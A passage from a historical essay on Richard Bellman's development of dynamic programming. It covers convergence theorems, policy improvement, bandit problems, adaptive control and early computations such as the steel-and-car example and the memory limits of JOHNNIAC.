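Bellman's own allocation problem, in which someone repeatedly splits a resource between two uses, has no discount factor. The shrinking of the resource takes the place of discounting. If *c* is the larger of the two fractions that survive, no more than *c*ⁿ*x* is left after *n* stages. With 100 units and *c* = 0.9, at most about 12 units are left after twenty stages. Bellman (1953), in *Computational Problems in the Theory of Dynamic Programming*, states an existence and uniqueness theorem for the problem, with the proof elsewhere. He assumes that the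 returns are continuous, increase with the amount used and are zero when nothing is used, and that the returns from *x*, *cx*, *c*²*x* and so on have a finite sum. Under these assumptions, exactly one continuous function that is zero at zero solves the equation.

Uniqueness follows from comparing two such solutions. Their difference at *x* can't exceed their largest difference over amounts up to *cx*, which can't exceed their largest difference up to *c*²*x*, and so on. Both functions are continuous and zero at zero, so these bounds shrink to zero and the two solutions must be equal. In the autobiography that Dreyfus excerpts, Bellman recalls his delight at finding that one simple argument handled most of his equations, and he may have meant something like this one.

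Lloyd Shapley also covered the discounted case in "Stochastic Games", which appeared in the same *Proceedings* in 1953 and which Bellman cited in his survey. In Shapley's game, two opponents' joint choices determine both the payment and the next state, and after every move there is some chance that play stops. He replaced the maximum in the equation with the value of a small two-person game and used the same shrinking argument, with the chance of stopping in place of the discount. If one player has no choices to make, the result is the discounted equation above. So by 1953 a mathematician had reached the central convergence result by studying games, not an applied problem such as managing a reservoir or a storeroom.

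"A Markovian Decision Process" considers undiscounted returns that continue indefinitely. Their total grows without limit, and Bellman asks how fast. If every decision leaves some chance of reaching every state, the total grows in proportion to the number of stages, at a rate that does not depend on the starting state. The machine example behaves similarly, although it doesn't meet that condition. In the long run, an owner who always repairs a worn machine has a machine in good condition two-thirds of the time and earns about 6.67 a month, whichever state she starts from. The result is a theorem about a limit, but an owner might also want to know the rate.

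### Guessing a policy and improving it

Bellman's other main result concerns what he called approximation in policy space, which means guessing what to do rather than guessing what each state is worth. If the machine's owner never repairs it, a worn machine is worth 4 and a good one about 14.67. Repairing a worn machine once and never again is worth half of 14.67, or 7.33, which is better than 4, so she should switch to repairing the machine whenever it is worn. Under this new policy, a good machine is worth 16 and a worn one 8. Running a worn machine for one month before returning to the policy would be worth only 6, so there is nothing left to improve. The values therefore satisfy the Bellman equation, and since it has only one solution, the policy is optimal.

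The new policy can never be worse than the old one. In each state, the owner picks the decision that is best if she follows the old policy from next month on. The old decision was among her options, so using the new decision once and then the old policy can't do worse than using the old policy throughout. Using the new decisions for two months can't do worse than using them for one, because after the first month she faces the same comparison again. The same argument applies to each further month, so she can use the new decisions forever without losing anything.

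In the survey, Bellman evaluates only the first guess in full and then goes back to ordinary substitution. For the machine, his method starts from 14.67 and 4 and gives 14.67 and 7.33, then 15.5 and 7.33, then 15.71 and 7.75. These numbers never fall, and each pass yields a policy that returns at least those amounts. This is slightly weaker than a guarantee that every policy beats the one before. The stronger guarantee requires evaluating each new policy in full, as Ronald Howard did in the method he published in 1960, now usually called policy iteration.

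Bellman had practical reasons for starting with a policy. People who run an operation usually have some idea of what to do, even if they have no idea of the shape of the value function. In his 1953 paper on computation, he suggests starting with a rule of thumb based on unit costs, and says that this is the way to use insight and intuition gained from experience. He adds that the whole point of solving a simple model is to get an approximate policy, which can serve as the first guess in a more complicated and realistic problem.

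Idealized models have a modest use in planning, where solving the easy version of a problem gives the planner a starting point for the real one.

The same paper gives an example of a solved problem. Under Bellman's theorem, when both uses of the resource have increasing returns, the owner should put everything into one use or the other at each stage. Suppose that *y* units return 4*y* in the first use, where 80 percent survives, and *y*² in the second, where half survives. The best policy is to put everything into the second use as long as more than 10 units are left, and everything into the first use after that. At exactly 10 units, the two choices are equally good. The first use returns 40, then 32, and so on, for a total of 200. One round of the second use returns 100 and leaves 5 units, which return another 100 in the first use.

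Bellman also knew that many returns in practice are close to zero for small amounts, then rise quickly, then level off, and that his theorems didn't cover such curves. So he had values computed for an example of this type and appended the graphs. The total return varied smoothly with the amount available, but the best way to split that amount changed in abrupt jumps. He suspected that some smoother policy would do almost as well, but said he had not verified this.

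### What came from sequential analysis

Before Bellman's papers, statisticians had already used the idea of choosing the best continuation from the current position to decide when to stop testing. During the war, researchers wanted to check the quality of ammunition while destroying as little of it as possible. Under Abraham Wald's sequential analysis, an inspector decides after each test whether to accept the lot, reject it or test another item, rather than fixing the sample size in advance. Klein describes how Arrow, Blackwell and Meyer Girshick reworked this theory at RAND in the summer of 1948. They published the result in 1949 as "Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems".

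For example, suppose that a lot of shells is either good or bad, and *p* is the current probability that it is bad. Accepting a bad lot costs 100, rejecting a good one also costs 100, and a test costs 4. A shell fails the test with probability 0.8 if the lot is bad and 0.2 if it is good. If *R*(*p*) is the lowest expected cost from here on, then

*R*(*p*) = min { 100*p*, 100(1 − *p*), 4 + average of *R*(*p*′) },

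where *p*′ is the probability after the next test. The three entries are the costs of accepting, rejecting and testing again. If the inspector starts with *p* = ½, he does best to go on testing until the failures outnumber the passes by two, or the passes outnumber the failures by two. The expected cost is about 17.6, compared with 50 if he decides without testing.

This is already a Bellman equation, with a minimum in place of the maximum. The state is *p*, and the rule gives the inspector an action for every value of *p*. Klein finds equations of the same kind in Bellman's work of 1951, and Bellman had spent the summer of 1949 working with Blackwell. In a 1958 review of the book, reprinted by MacTutor, the statistician Jack Kiefer named Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz as predecessors who had used the approach.

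Bellman's contribution, as Arrow later acknowledged, was generality. In a 1951 memorandum that Klein cites, Bellman describes a class of problems in which each operation changes a set of parameters and the aim after any number of operations is the same as at the start. He says the resulting recurrence relations are useful for both theory and computation. The debt to sequential analysis is weak evidence that dynamic programming began as pure theory, because although generalizing is typical mathematician's work, the method Bellman generalized was for inspecting munitions.

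The generality also made the theory somewhat less precise. Bellman recalled that when his colleague Oliver Gross objected that the principle of optimality was not rigorous, he replied, "Of course not. It's not even precise." The reviewer F. G. Foster complained in 1959 that Bellman had not clearly stated what conditions a process must meet for the principle to apply, and would have liked to see an example where it fails.

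### From the survey to the book

Bellman's 1954 survey provides some of the best evidence for the theoretical reading. Two of its five problems are the allocation problem and the gold-mining problem. The other three are a problem about eigenvalues (the special values for which a differential equation has a nontrivial solution), a game in which two players try to ruin each other, and a problem in the calculus of variations, a subject for which Air Force planners needed no new approach.

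In the classical problem, one chooses a curve *y*(*t*) to maximize the integral of *F*(*x*, *y*) over a period of length *T*, while *x* starts at *c* and changes at the rate *G*(*x*, *y*). Bellman treats this as a decision made afresh at every instant. Let *f*(*c*, *T*) be the best total. If one holds *y* at some value *v* for a very short time *S*, one collects about *F*(*c*, *v*)*S*, and *x* moves to about *c* + *G*(*c*, *v*)*S*. Hence

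*f*(*c*, *T* + *S*) ≈ max over *v* of [ *F*(*c*, *v*)*S* + *f*(*c* + *G*(*c*, *v*)*S*, *T*) ].

Subtracting *f*(*c*, *T*), dividing by *S* and letting *S* shrink to zero gives

∂*f*/∂*T* = max over *v* of [ *F*(*c*, *v*) + *G*(*c*, *v*) ∂*f*/∂*c* ].

Bellman uses this to recover the Euler equation, which has been the standard condition for a best curve since the eighteenth century. He says that his derivation is formal and assumes that the maximum exists and the functions have all the derivatives he needs. He also points out that the new form is useful for allocation and investment problems, which often have limits, such as not spending more than one has. These limits make the classical method awkward, but in the new equation one simply takes the maximum over the values of *v* that they allow.

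The 1957 book has a similar mixture. Bellman divides it into eleven chapters, which fall into three groups by their starting points:

| Starting point | Chapters | Pages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allocation, gold mining, inventory and production bottlenecks | I, II, V, VI, VII, VIII | 173 |
| General structure, existence and uniqueness | III, IV | 71 |
| Calculus of variations, games and Markovian decision processes | IX, X, XI | 93 |

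Just over half of the main text therefore starts from a problem that an organization might have. Control engineering has no chapter of its own, although Bellman mentions it in the opening lines of chapter I, *A Multi-Stage Allocation Process*. This division slightly overstates the applied share, because chapter I, like chapter IV, contains existence and uniqueness theorems. Martin Beckmann, who reviewed the book in 1960, also thought that its opening allocation problem had little intrinsic interest. He had no such doubt about the gold-mining problem, which he called "obviously a military mission problem in disguise".

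The book did not supply ready-made numerical results. None of the nine reviews that MacTutor excerpts mentions a table of them. John Danskin, writing in *Operations Research*, complained that Bellman often introduced a problem as if he had solved it, set up the equations, and then said that a large enough machine could do the rest with suitable approximations, though he granted that Bellman reached an answer in a great many other places. S. Vajda said more gently that the equation was usually easy to write down but might not be easy to solve.

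The book was not especially demanding as pure mathematics either. Foster found the mathematics "nowhere very deep", and Beckmann noted that Bellman left important proofs to the reader or postponed them to a second volume. About a quarter of the book is exercises and research problems, on subjects including missile design and crossing a desert by jeep. Preston Hammer wrote in *Science* that the book developed mathematics in response to problems in business, military affairs and engineering, and was not primarily about mathematics. Despite his complaints, Danskin thought it the most important book on mathematical methods in operations research to appear for several years.

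### What the theorems say about his aims

The infinite process supports reading dynamic programming as idealized theory, because no client has infinitely many decisions to make. In the survey, Bellman calls the process "fictitious" and says he considers it for mathematical purposes. The existence and uniqueness theorems are mostly about this process, and the survey's applications to the calculus of variations and eigenvalues are for mathematicians. The survey also lacks numerical results. Together, these points make a respectable case that Bellman was building a general theory and leaving its uses to others.

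In the paper on computation, however, Bellman introduces the infinite process as a preliminary approximation. A fifty-stage problem requires finding fifty value functions, one for each number of stages remaining, but if the process is assumed never to end, there is only one function to find. So the assumption that looks most remote from practice also saved work. It can be very accurate, too. In the machine example, the values for a ten-month problem differ from the infinite ones by only about 0.01.

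The convergence theorems can be read in the same two ways. A pure mathematician might prove that repeated substitution converges because he wants to know that a solution exists, but anyone about to carry out the substitution also wants the theorem, as assurance that the calculation will settle down. Bellman says in the same paper, from August 1953, that a theory with pretensions to application "stands or falls upon its ability to produce numbers". He prepared that paper for a symposium on numerical methods in Santa Monica, while the survey he presented in Laramie a month later was for the American Mathematical Society. The two texts probably differ more because of their audiences than because of any change in what he wanted.

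This is a general problem with using journal articles as evidence. Mathematical journals publish theorems, and they would not have printed a table of bombing results even if the Air Force had been willing to release it. Of the 50 entries in the survey's bibliography, 24 are RAND documents, so a reader who counts theorems in journals is counting a selected part of the work. Most of these documents are papers and reports rather than research memoranda, and many are theoretical, so they don't amount to a large body of applied work missing from the journals.

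The theorems also leave out the computation each pass requires, which mattered a great deal in practice. The error bound limits the number of passes and doesn't depend on the number of states. But every pass has to visit every state, so the convergence proof doesn't help with the curse of dimensionality.

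## Decisions when the probabilities are unknown

The gold-mine owner in Bellman's problem knows exactly how likely each mine is to wreck his machine. A real owner would have to learn this by digging, so each dig would give him information as well as gold. Bellman worked on decisions of this kind, on and off, from 1951 to the early 1960s. Of all his work, this most resembles a general theory of agents, because the decision-maker starts without knowing the probabilities and learns about them while acting.

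### Beliefs as part of the state

A player has a limited number of free pulls on two slot machines. Each machine pays a dollar or nothing, with a fixed probability that she doesn't know. She wants to win as much as she can on average. Bellman called this the two-machine problem, according to Jacko's *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019). Its usual name, the two-armed bandit, first appeared in a 1956 paper by Bradt, Johnson and Karlin.

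Pulling the machines changes only her knowledge of them, so the state has to describe what she knows. The same was true of the ammunition inspector in sequential analysis, whose state was the current probability that the lot was bad. A state that includes what the decision-maker has learned about unknown probabilities is called an information state.

Suppose that the player starts with a uniform prior, which means that she regards every payout probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *m* wins and *n* losses on a machine, Bayes' rule weights each possible probability *p* by *p*ᵐ(1 − *p*)ⁿ, the chance that it would have produced that record. The average of *p* under these weights is

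(*m* + 1)/(*m* + *n* + 2).

The player should put the chance of a win at 1/2 on an untried machine, 2/3 after one win and 1/3 after one loss. The order of the wins and losses doesn't matter, so she only needs to count each machine's wins and losses.

Let *V*ₙ(*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*) be the most she can expect to win with *n* pulls left, after *a* wins and *b* losses on A, and *c* wins and *d* losses on B. Write *P* = (*a* + 1)/(*a* + *b* + 2) and *Q* = (*c* + 1)/(*c* + *d* + 2). With *V*₀ = 0, the Bellman equation is

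*V*ₙ(*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*) = max { *P*[1 + *V*ₙ₋₁(*a* + 1, *b*, *c*, *d*)] + (1 − *P*) *V*ₙ₋₁(*a*, *b* + 1, *c*, *d*), *Q*[1 + *V*ₙ₋₁(*a*, *b*, *c* + 1, *d*)] + (1 − *Q*) *V*ₙ₋₁(*a*, *b*, *c*, *d* + 1) }.

The first entry is for pulling A and the second for pulling B. This is an ordinary Bellman equation with known probabilities, because *P* and *Q* can be calculated from the record. The player's ignorance affects only how *P* and *Q* change from one pull to the next.

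The equation can favour the machine with the worse odds. Suppose that she knows A pays 54 percent of the time and has never tried B, which she puts at 50 percent. With one pull left she should choose A. With two left, pulling A twice wins 1.08 on average. If she tries B first, there is an even chance that it pays, in which case she stays with it at 2/3. Otherwise she goes back to A at 0.54. Her average total is

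0.5 + (0.667 + 0.54)/2 = 1.103.

She gives up 0.04 on the first pull and gains 0.063 on the second, because she can use what she learned from the first. With two pulls left, B is worth trying first as long as A's known probability of success is below 5/9 (about 0.556). With three pulls left, the limit rises to 13/22 (about 0.591), because she has more pulls in which to benefit if B turns out to be better.

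She should not always go back to A after a loss on B, either. If A pays 35 percent of the time and B loses the first of three pulls, she estimates B's chance of paying at 1/3, slightly below A's. She should still try B again, because a win would raise her estimate to 1/2 before the last pull. Berry proved in *A Bernoulli Two-armed Bandit* that, when two independent machines both have unknown odds, a player who was right to pull one should pull it again if it pays.

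Solving the equation by working backwards requires a value for every possible record. If only B's odds are unknown, 50 pulls of B can produce anything from 0 to 50 wins, which makes 51 information states. If both machines' odds are unknown, the record after 50 pulls consists of four counts that add up to 50, and there are 53 × 52 × 51/6 = 23,426 such records. A third machine with unknown odds would raise the number to 3,478,761.

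These numbers are tiny compared with the number of histories. Each pull of two machines has four possible results, so 50 pulls can go in about 10³⁰ different ways. But the counts still show the curse of dimensionality, which here comes from tracking what is known rather than stocks or bombs. Jacko says the computing load long held back practical use of this approach, though he also finds that people can solve much larger problems exactly than commonly believed.

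### Who had the problem

Doctors faced something like the two-machine problem long before Bellman wrote about it. The biostatistician William Thompson first stated it in 1933. He thought it would matter where data arrived slowly or where "the individuals treated are valuable", as in a trial of two treatments, where finding out which is better means giving some patients the worse one. The statistician Peter Whittle later said that Allied analysts had also worked on the problem during the war, and that it exhausted them so much that someone suggested dropping it over Germany as intellectual sabotage.

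A client for Bellman's version is harder to find. Bellman's survey lists "A Problem in the Sequential Design of Experiments" as a RAND paper by November 1954, and the Indian statistical journal *Sankhyā* published it in 1956. Bellman let the play go on forever and discounted later wins, so the theory of discounted returns applied. The list of possible records is then endless, but a player can cut it off with little loss. With a discount factor of 0.9, everything she could win after the fiftieth pull is worth at most about five cents at the start.

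The title suggests a problem faced by an experimenter rather than a general or a storekeeper. RAND also issued the work in its P series, which the catalogue entry for Bellman's 1953 paper on computation describes as work that authors usually did on their own time, for their own fields. That makes it less likely that the work was done for a client, but doesn't rule it out, because Bellman and Lehman's gold-mining paper was also in the P series and came from a study of bombers.

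Bellman's earliest work on learning probably came from a different source, psychology. In the summer of 1951, while also working on the gold-mining problem, he studied an equation from "learning processes" with Theodore Harris and Harold Shapiro. In the autobiography that Dreyfus excerpts, Bellman says that they wrote a long paper but never published it, and that Samuel Karlin published some results on the equation. In August 1952, RAND issued "Studies on Functional Equations Occurring in Decision Processes" by the three men. If this is the same paper, Bellman presumably meant that it never appeared in a journal.

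Psychologists at the time were describing learning with simple probability models. For example, suppose that a rat in a maze turns left with probability *x*, and that whichever way it turns, it becomes more likely to turn that way again. A left turn raises *x* to *x* + *k*(1 − *x*), and a right turn lowers it to *x* − *kx*. If *f*(*x*) is the probability that the rat ends up always turning left, then

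*f*(*x*) = *x f*(*x* + *k*(1 − *x*)) + (1 − *x*) *f*(*x* − *kx*).

The solution is *f*(*x*) = *x*, because the average change in *x* is zero. The equation contains no maximum, since the rat isn't looking for the best policy. It describes how a creature learns, whereas the slot-machine equation gives the best way for a player to act while learning.

Bellman's 1954 bibliography includes two articles on such models from the *Psychological Review*, and RAND ran its own psychological experiments. Flood's *On Game-Learning Theory and Some Decision-Making Experiments* reports on games in which a player tries to improve his strategy as he plays. But Bellman used the term "learning processes" loosely. The one sentence on them in his survey also covers a RAND paper by Johnson and Karlin on the best way to sample from two populations, which is much closer to the problem of the two slot machines. So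 the 1951 work shows that he was interested in learning early on, but not that he set out to describe an ideal learner.

### Adaptive control

In *Dynamic Programming and Adaptive Processes* (1959), Bellman and his RAND colleague Robert Kalaba treated unknown probabilities as a general problem of control and sorted decision processes into levels. At level zero the decision-maker knows the outcome of each decision. At level one she knows the probabilities of the outcomes. At level two the probabilities are fixed but unknown, and she starts from an estimate that she revises as evidence comes in. Bellman and Kalaba noted that more levels could be built in the same way, but they stopped at level two.

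In Bellman and Kalaba's most general version, the state consists of the physical state and an "information pattern", the decision-maker's current estimate of the whole probability distribution of outcomes. The value function then depends on another function, and no table can list all possible functions. Even if probabilities are rounded to the nearest tenth, ten possible outcomes give 92,378 distributions, and the planner would need a separate value for each of them in every physical state. They say that this "effectively prevents" a computational solution.

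They therefore assume that the decision-maker knows the form of the distribution and is uncertain only about a few parameters. In their example, a controller tries to keep an error *u* close to zero. At each step the error becomes *au* + *v* + *r*, where *v* is a correction the controller chooses within limits, and *r* is a disturbance that is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. The penalty is *b* times the square of the error after each step, plus the size of the final error.

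They set the problem up first without disturbances, then with *p* known, and finally with *p* unknown. In the last case the controller counts *m* steps with a disturbance and *n* without. If *p*ₘₙ is its estimate of *p* after that record, the least expected cost with *N* steps to go is

*f*_N(*u*, *m*, *n*) = min over *v* of { *p*ₘₙ[*b*(*au* + *v* + 1)² + *f*_N₋₁(*au* + *v* + 1, *m* + 1, *n*)] + (1 − *p*ₘₙ)[*b*(*au* + *v*)² + *f*_N₋₁(*au* + *v*, *m*, *n* + 1)] },

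for *N* of 2 or more. Three numbers have replaced a number and a function.

For example, suppose that *a* = 1, only the squared error counts, and the error is now 0.2. If the controller began with a uniform prior and disturbances have come in three of the four steps so far, the estimated chance of another is 4/6. With one step left, the best correction is −0.87 if the limits allow it, which cancels the present error and the expected disturbance.

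This controller's problem is easier than the slot-machine player's. The controller can calculate each disturbance from the new error, whatever correction it made, so it never has to accept a worse correction in order to learn. The player learns only about the machine she pulls. The example therefore leaves out the conflict between learning and earning, which makes the two-machine problem hard and which one would most expect a theory of agents to address.

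Bellman and Kalaba give no numerical results for the example and say that the computation is "by no means routine". A year earlier, in *Dynamic Programming and Stochastic Control Processes* (1958), Bellman had warned that computer memory limited the method mainly to systems of first or second order. Bellman and Kalaba were still aiming at computation. In *Dynamic Programming and Feedback Control* (1959), they emphasized methods suited to fast digital computers. That November, in *On adaptive control processes* (1959), they promised feasible algorithms, but described both the theory and the construction of adaptive controllers as in their infancy. Their illustration was the Van der Pol equation, which engineers use for oscillating electrical circuits. Kalaba used the same equation in *Some aspects of adaptive control processes* (1959) for a controller that has only partial information about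 its own objective.

The November paper calls the military and commercial implications of such devices "impressive" and mentions strong interest in the United States and the Soviet Union. This was a reason to fund the research, not a problem posed by a client. The paper on levels mentions no missile, aircraft or customer, and leaves specific applications to later papers.

Bellman's book *Adaptive Control Processes* (1961) is mostly about other kinds of control, despite its title. The two chapters on adaptive processes are the fifteenth and sixteenth of eighteen, and take up 25 of about 240 pages. They repeat the example with the disturbances and end with the two-armed bandit. An earlier chapter on games covers pursuit, including how to minimize a pursuer's miss distance, which is plainly relevant to guided missiles. Klein says that trajectories in the space race were the major application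 of Bellman's control work in the later 1950s. The clients were clearly interested in control, but a missile designer could want the best trajectory without asking for a machine that learned the probabilities itself.

### Rational agents or machines that learn

The adaptive work can reasonably be read as a theory of agents in general. Bellman and Kalaba want a foundation for broad classes of processes, and they compare a self-adjusting mechanism to science, which also improves its theories by experiment. They consider more kinds of uncertainty than steering a missile would require, observing that a decision-maker may not know which decisions are open to her, what effects they would have, how long the process will last, or even what its purpose is.

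Bellman went further in a later RAND memorandum, *Dynamic Programming, Learning, and Adaptive Processes*, written in 1963 or after. A decision-maker who doesn't know a probability distribution can treat it as drawn at random from a family of distributions. If he doesn't know the family either, he can treat that as drawn at random from a set of families. Bellman suggested that a learner might recognize when its simple model of uncertainty was failing and move to a more sophisticated one, and he connected this with "levels of intelligence" in automata.

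But Bellman and Kalaba call the use of probabilities and averages an "artifice" and defend it by its success in physics, not by arguing that a rational agent must behave as their equations prescribe. They say that Bayes' rule is reasonable but "not the only one possible". A theory of rational agents would need an argument like the one Leonard Savage made in 1954, that anyone whose preferences met certain conditions of consistency would act as if maximizing an average under some set of probabilities. Bellman and Kalaba neither give such an argument nor cite his. Their terms "decision-making device" and "controlling element" are the language of engineers who want a machine to work when its designers lack information.

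The order of the work also counts against the idealized reading, since Bellman had already applied dynamic programming to bombers and inventories before he extended it to decision makers who must learn the probabilities. In the 1951 memorandum that Klein quotes, he mentions acquiring information between operations, but he may have meant only seeing whether the mining machine had survived. The 1954 survey has one sentence on learning, and none of the eleven chapter titles in Bellman's 1957 book mentions it. In the passages that Dreyfus quotes, Bellman recalls deciding, around 1954, to start with deterministic control and modify it in stages to handle deeper kinds of uncertainty.

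This part of Bellman's work still fits the idealized reading best, because the theory is very general, with few numbers and no obvious client. The later memorandum says that numerical answers are "nowhere near a satisfactory situation" and that the standard methods fail when the state has about ten dimensions or contains functions. But Bellman and Kalaba cared whether the answers could be computed. They wrote down the general equation, then took what they called the "decisive step" of giving up its generality because it hindered computation. AIXI, by contrast, stays general by using a prior over all computable environments, and as a result cannot be computed.

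## What was computed, on which machines and how large

By August 1953, Bellman had numerical results for one of his equations. His RAND paper on computation that month gave curves for the problem of repeatedly dividing a resource between two uses. Bellman took the return from *y* units in the first use to be *e* to the power −10/*y*, which is almost nothing for one unit, 0.14 for five, 0.37 for ten and 0.82 for fifty. The second use had a curve of the same shape. Each time the resource was divided, 80 percent of the amount put into the first use survived, and 90 percent of the amount put into the second. He also tried other sets of values.

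This is a small calculation, because the state is a single number, the amount left. Suppose the resource comes in whole units, up to fifty. Each stage then requires trying every way of splitting every amount, about 1,300 splits, and adding the immediate returns from each split to the value of the resource that remains. At one sum a minute, a person with a desk calculator would finish a stage in about 22 hours. Bellman names neither a machine nor the people who did the work, and he didn't need an electronic computer for a problem of this size.

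RAND's computer JOHNNIAC, which followed a design by John von Neumann and was named after him, began running in 1953. Klein says that RAND researchers could write instructions for it that year. People called this work coding, since "programming" still meant planning. Bellman's coder was Stuart Dreyfus, who later became his co-author. The bibliography of Bellman's *Some new techniques in the dynamic programming solution of variational problems* (1958) lists a paper on solving allocation problems that Dreyfus gave at an industrial seminar in June 1956. In *Computational Aspects of Dynamic Programming* (1957), Dreyfus set out to isolate the main difficulties characteristic of all dynamic-programming solutions, so he had probably tried several by then. These dates fit Bellman's recollection that he turned to numerical work in earnest only after about 1954, as computers became available.

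Some of the computing dealt with practical engineering and military problems. In 1955 John Little published a study on using stored water in a hydroelectric system, the problem Massé had faced in the Pyrenees. In 1957 Cartaino and Dreyfus wrote *Application of Dynamic Programming to the Airplane Minimum Time-to-Climb Problem*. Klein also cites a 1957 RAND memorandum about guided missiles and a fixed set of targets, the third in a series by Bellman on computational solutions. Bellman claimed there that the method could determine how many missiles to use, how many targets to attack and which missile should go where. The version for the public journals was tamer, as it had been for the gold-mining problem.

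### Making steel in order to make cars

One of those public versions is complete enough to follow from start to finish. In Bellman and Dreyfus (1958), in *On the Computational Solution of Dynamic Programming Processes*, a planner controls a steel industry and a car industry and wants as many cars as possible over fifteen periods. The state consists of two numbers, the stock of steel, *c*₁, and the capacity of the steel mills, *c*₂. In each period she divides the stock among three uses:

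- She can use steel to make more steel. Each unit becomes two by the next period, but she can't put in more than the mills can handle.
- She can expand the mills. Each unit of steel adds 0.4 to their capacity.
- She can make cars, one unit of cars from each unit of steel, but from no more than 20 percent of the stock.

Call the three amounts *z*ₛ, *z*ₘ and *z*ₐ. If *f*ₙ(*c*₁, *c*₂) is the largest number of cars she can make with *n* periods left, then

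*f*ₙ(*c*₁, *c*₂) = max [ *z*ₐ + *f*ₙ₋₁(2*z*ₛ, *c*₂ + 0.4*z*ₘ) ],

where the maximum is over all divisions of the stock that respect the limits.

A straightforward calculation would need a table with an entry for every pair of stock and capacity. Bellman and Dreyfus avoided it by noticing that everything in the problem is proportional. A planner with twice the steel and twice the capacity can make twice the cars, so

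*f*ₙ(*c*₁, *c*₂) = *c*₁ *f*ₙ(1, *c*₂/*c*₁).

Only the ratio of capacity to stock matters. They kept one list of values for ratios up to 1 and a second list, with stock and capacity reversed, for ratios above 1. If each list has 100 entries, the machine stores 200 numbers instead of 10,000.

The lists also remove a nuisance that Bellman and Dreyfus call the expanding grid. Steel stocks grow from period to period, so an ordinary table for the last period has to cover a much wider range than the table for the first. Even for modest starting stocks, the backward calculation would have to begin with a huge table. Ratios stay on the same two lists in every period.

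The number of decisions to compare also shrinks. There are 5,151 ways to divide the steel among three uses in steps of one percent. But because all the relations are linear, at least one of the best divisions always lies at a corner of the permitted region, where as many quantities as possible are at their limits. Bellman and Dreyfus found seven possible corners. Two of them produce no new steel and so end the whole process, which leaves five to compare.

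The backward calculation then goes as follows. With one period left, steel is useful only for cars, so she uses the permitted 20 percent and *f*₁ = 0.2*c*₁. With two periods left, she again makes all the cars she can, and puts as much as possible of the remaining steel through the mills. Each unit becomes two, of which a fifth can go into cars, so it is worth 0.4. Hence

*f*₂(*c*₁, *c*₂) = 0.2*c*₁ + 0.4 × (the smaller of *c*₂ and 0.8*c*₁).

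With three periods left, a stock of 1 and a capacity of 0.6, she can put 0.6 into steel and 0.4 into the mills if she makes no cars. The stock then becomes 1.2 and the capacity 0.76, a ratio of 0.633. The list for two periods gives 0.453 at that ratio, and multiplying by the stock of 1.2 gives 0.544. If she makes cars from 0.2 of the steel, she can put 0.6 into steel and 0.2 into the mills. The next ratio is then 0.567, the list gives 0.427, and the total is 0.2 + 1.2 × 0.427 = 0.712. This is more than 0.544, so she should make cars. The machine stores 0.712 as the value at the ratio 0.6, along with a label for the corner that produced it.

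The machine does this for every ratio on the two lists, puts the new lists in place of the old ones, and goes back another period. After fifteen rounds it has a complete policy, giving the best corner for each ratio and each number of periods left. To see what the policy does from a particular start, Bellman and Dreyfus turned to a hand calculator. They began with a stock of 1 and a capacity of 1, looked up the corner, worked out the next stock and capacity, and looked up the next corner. These are some of the steps:

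| Period | Stock of steel | Mill capacity | Ratio | Steel used for cars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.4 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 8 | 6.44 | 3.99 | 0.62 | 1.29 |
| 9 | 7.98 | 4.45 | 0.56 | 1.60 |
| 15 | 18.42 | 10.62 | 0.58 | 3.68 |

The planner makes no cars for seven periods and then as many as the limit allows. The printed total is 18.853. The hand calculation has an error in the fifth period, where the capacity should be 2.104 rather than 2.096, and the cars in that column add up to slightly less than the total. Repeating the fifteen steps with correct arithmetic gives the printed total to the last digit.

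Bellman and Dreyfus also tried the effect of a single mistake. If the planner makes cars in the first period and acts optimally after that, they say, she loses 8 percent of the output. (The loss is nearer 7 percent if one counts the cars from that first period, which they may have left out.)

The steel and car problem meets the criterion of having been computed, though the article gives neither the machine nor the running time. No client had exactly this problem, since real economies have more than two industries and the article assumes that the car factories have unlimited capacity. Bellman and Dreyfus call the reduction from two dimensions to one the study's most significant contribution. They used the steel and car industries mainly to learn how to compute.

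### What fits in a memory

Their pride in saving one dimension makes sense given how small computer memories were. By 1955 JOHNNIAC had 4,096 words of magnetic-core memory, which replaced a much smaller vacuum-tube memory. Each word could hold one number. The table below compares the size of the value table, at 100 grid values for each state variable, with the finest grid that 4,096 words could hold.

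| State variables | Entries at 100 values each | Values per variable in 4,096 words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 4,096 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 64 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 16 |
| 4 | 100,000,000 | 8 |

This is the curse of dimensionality in practice. The figures in the last column are too high, because the memory also had to hold the instructions and, usually, the old table while the new one was filled in. With three state variables and two tables, a planner could use at most 12 values for each variable. An inventory manager with three kinds of engine could therefore count each kind only from 0 to 11. Drums and tapes could hold more numbers but took longer to access.

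Computing time grows just as fast. Suppose a machine can evaluate a thousand options a second, each state offers 100 possible decisions, and there are thirty stages. With one state variable at 100 values, the calculation takes five minutes. With two it takes more than eight hours, and with three about 35 days. More decision variables add to the time, because the machine has to search all their combinations in every state. Bellman's *Multi-Dimensional Maximization and Dynamic Programming* (1957) deals with difficulties of this kind and with special types of problem that avoid them.

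But counting the state variables can exaggerate the memory needed. In the climb problem, a pilot wants to get from takeoff to a given altitude and speed in the least time. The state has two variables, altitude and speed, because the pilot can use the engine's spare power to gain either. In a simple version, the aircraft moves on a grid of altitudes and speeds, and each move takes it either one step up at constant speed or one step faster at constant altitude.

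The calculation starts at the target, where the remaining time is zero, and works back. Suppose that, from a grid point, climbing a step takes 40 seconds and leads to a point with a stored time of 200 seconds, while accelerating a step takes 25 seconds and leads to a point with a stored time of 230. Climbing gives a total of 240 seconds and accelerating 255, so one stores 240 at this point and marks it "climb". Once every point has a time and a mark, following the marks from takeoff gives the pilot's route.

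With 100 steps in each direction, there are about 9 × 10⁵⁸ possible routes but only 10,201 grid points, which is still more than 4,096. But the time at any point depends only on the point above it and the point beside it, so the machine can work through the grid one altitude at a time, keeping about a hundred of these times in memory and printing the marks as it goes. A trajectory problem with two state variables could fit comfortably on a machine that had no room for an inventory problem with two state variables, because stocks can rise as well as fall and each new value may depend on the whole previous table.

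### Prices, polynomials and a limit on both

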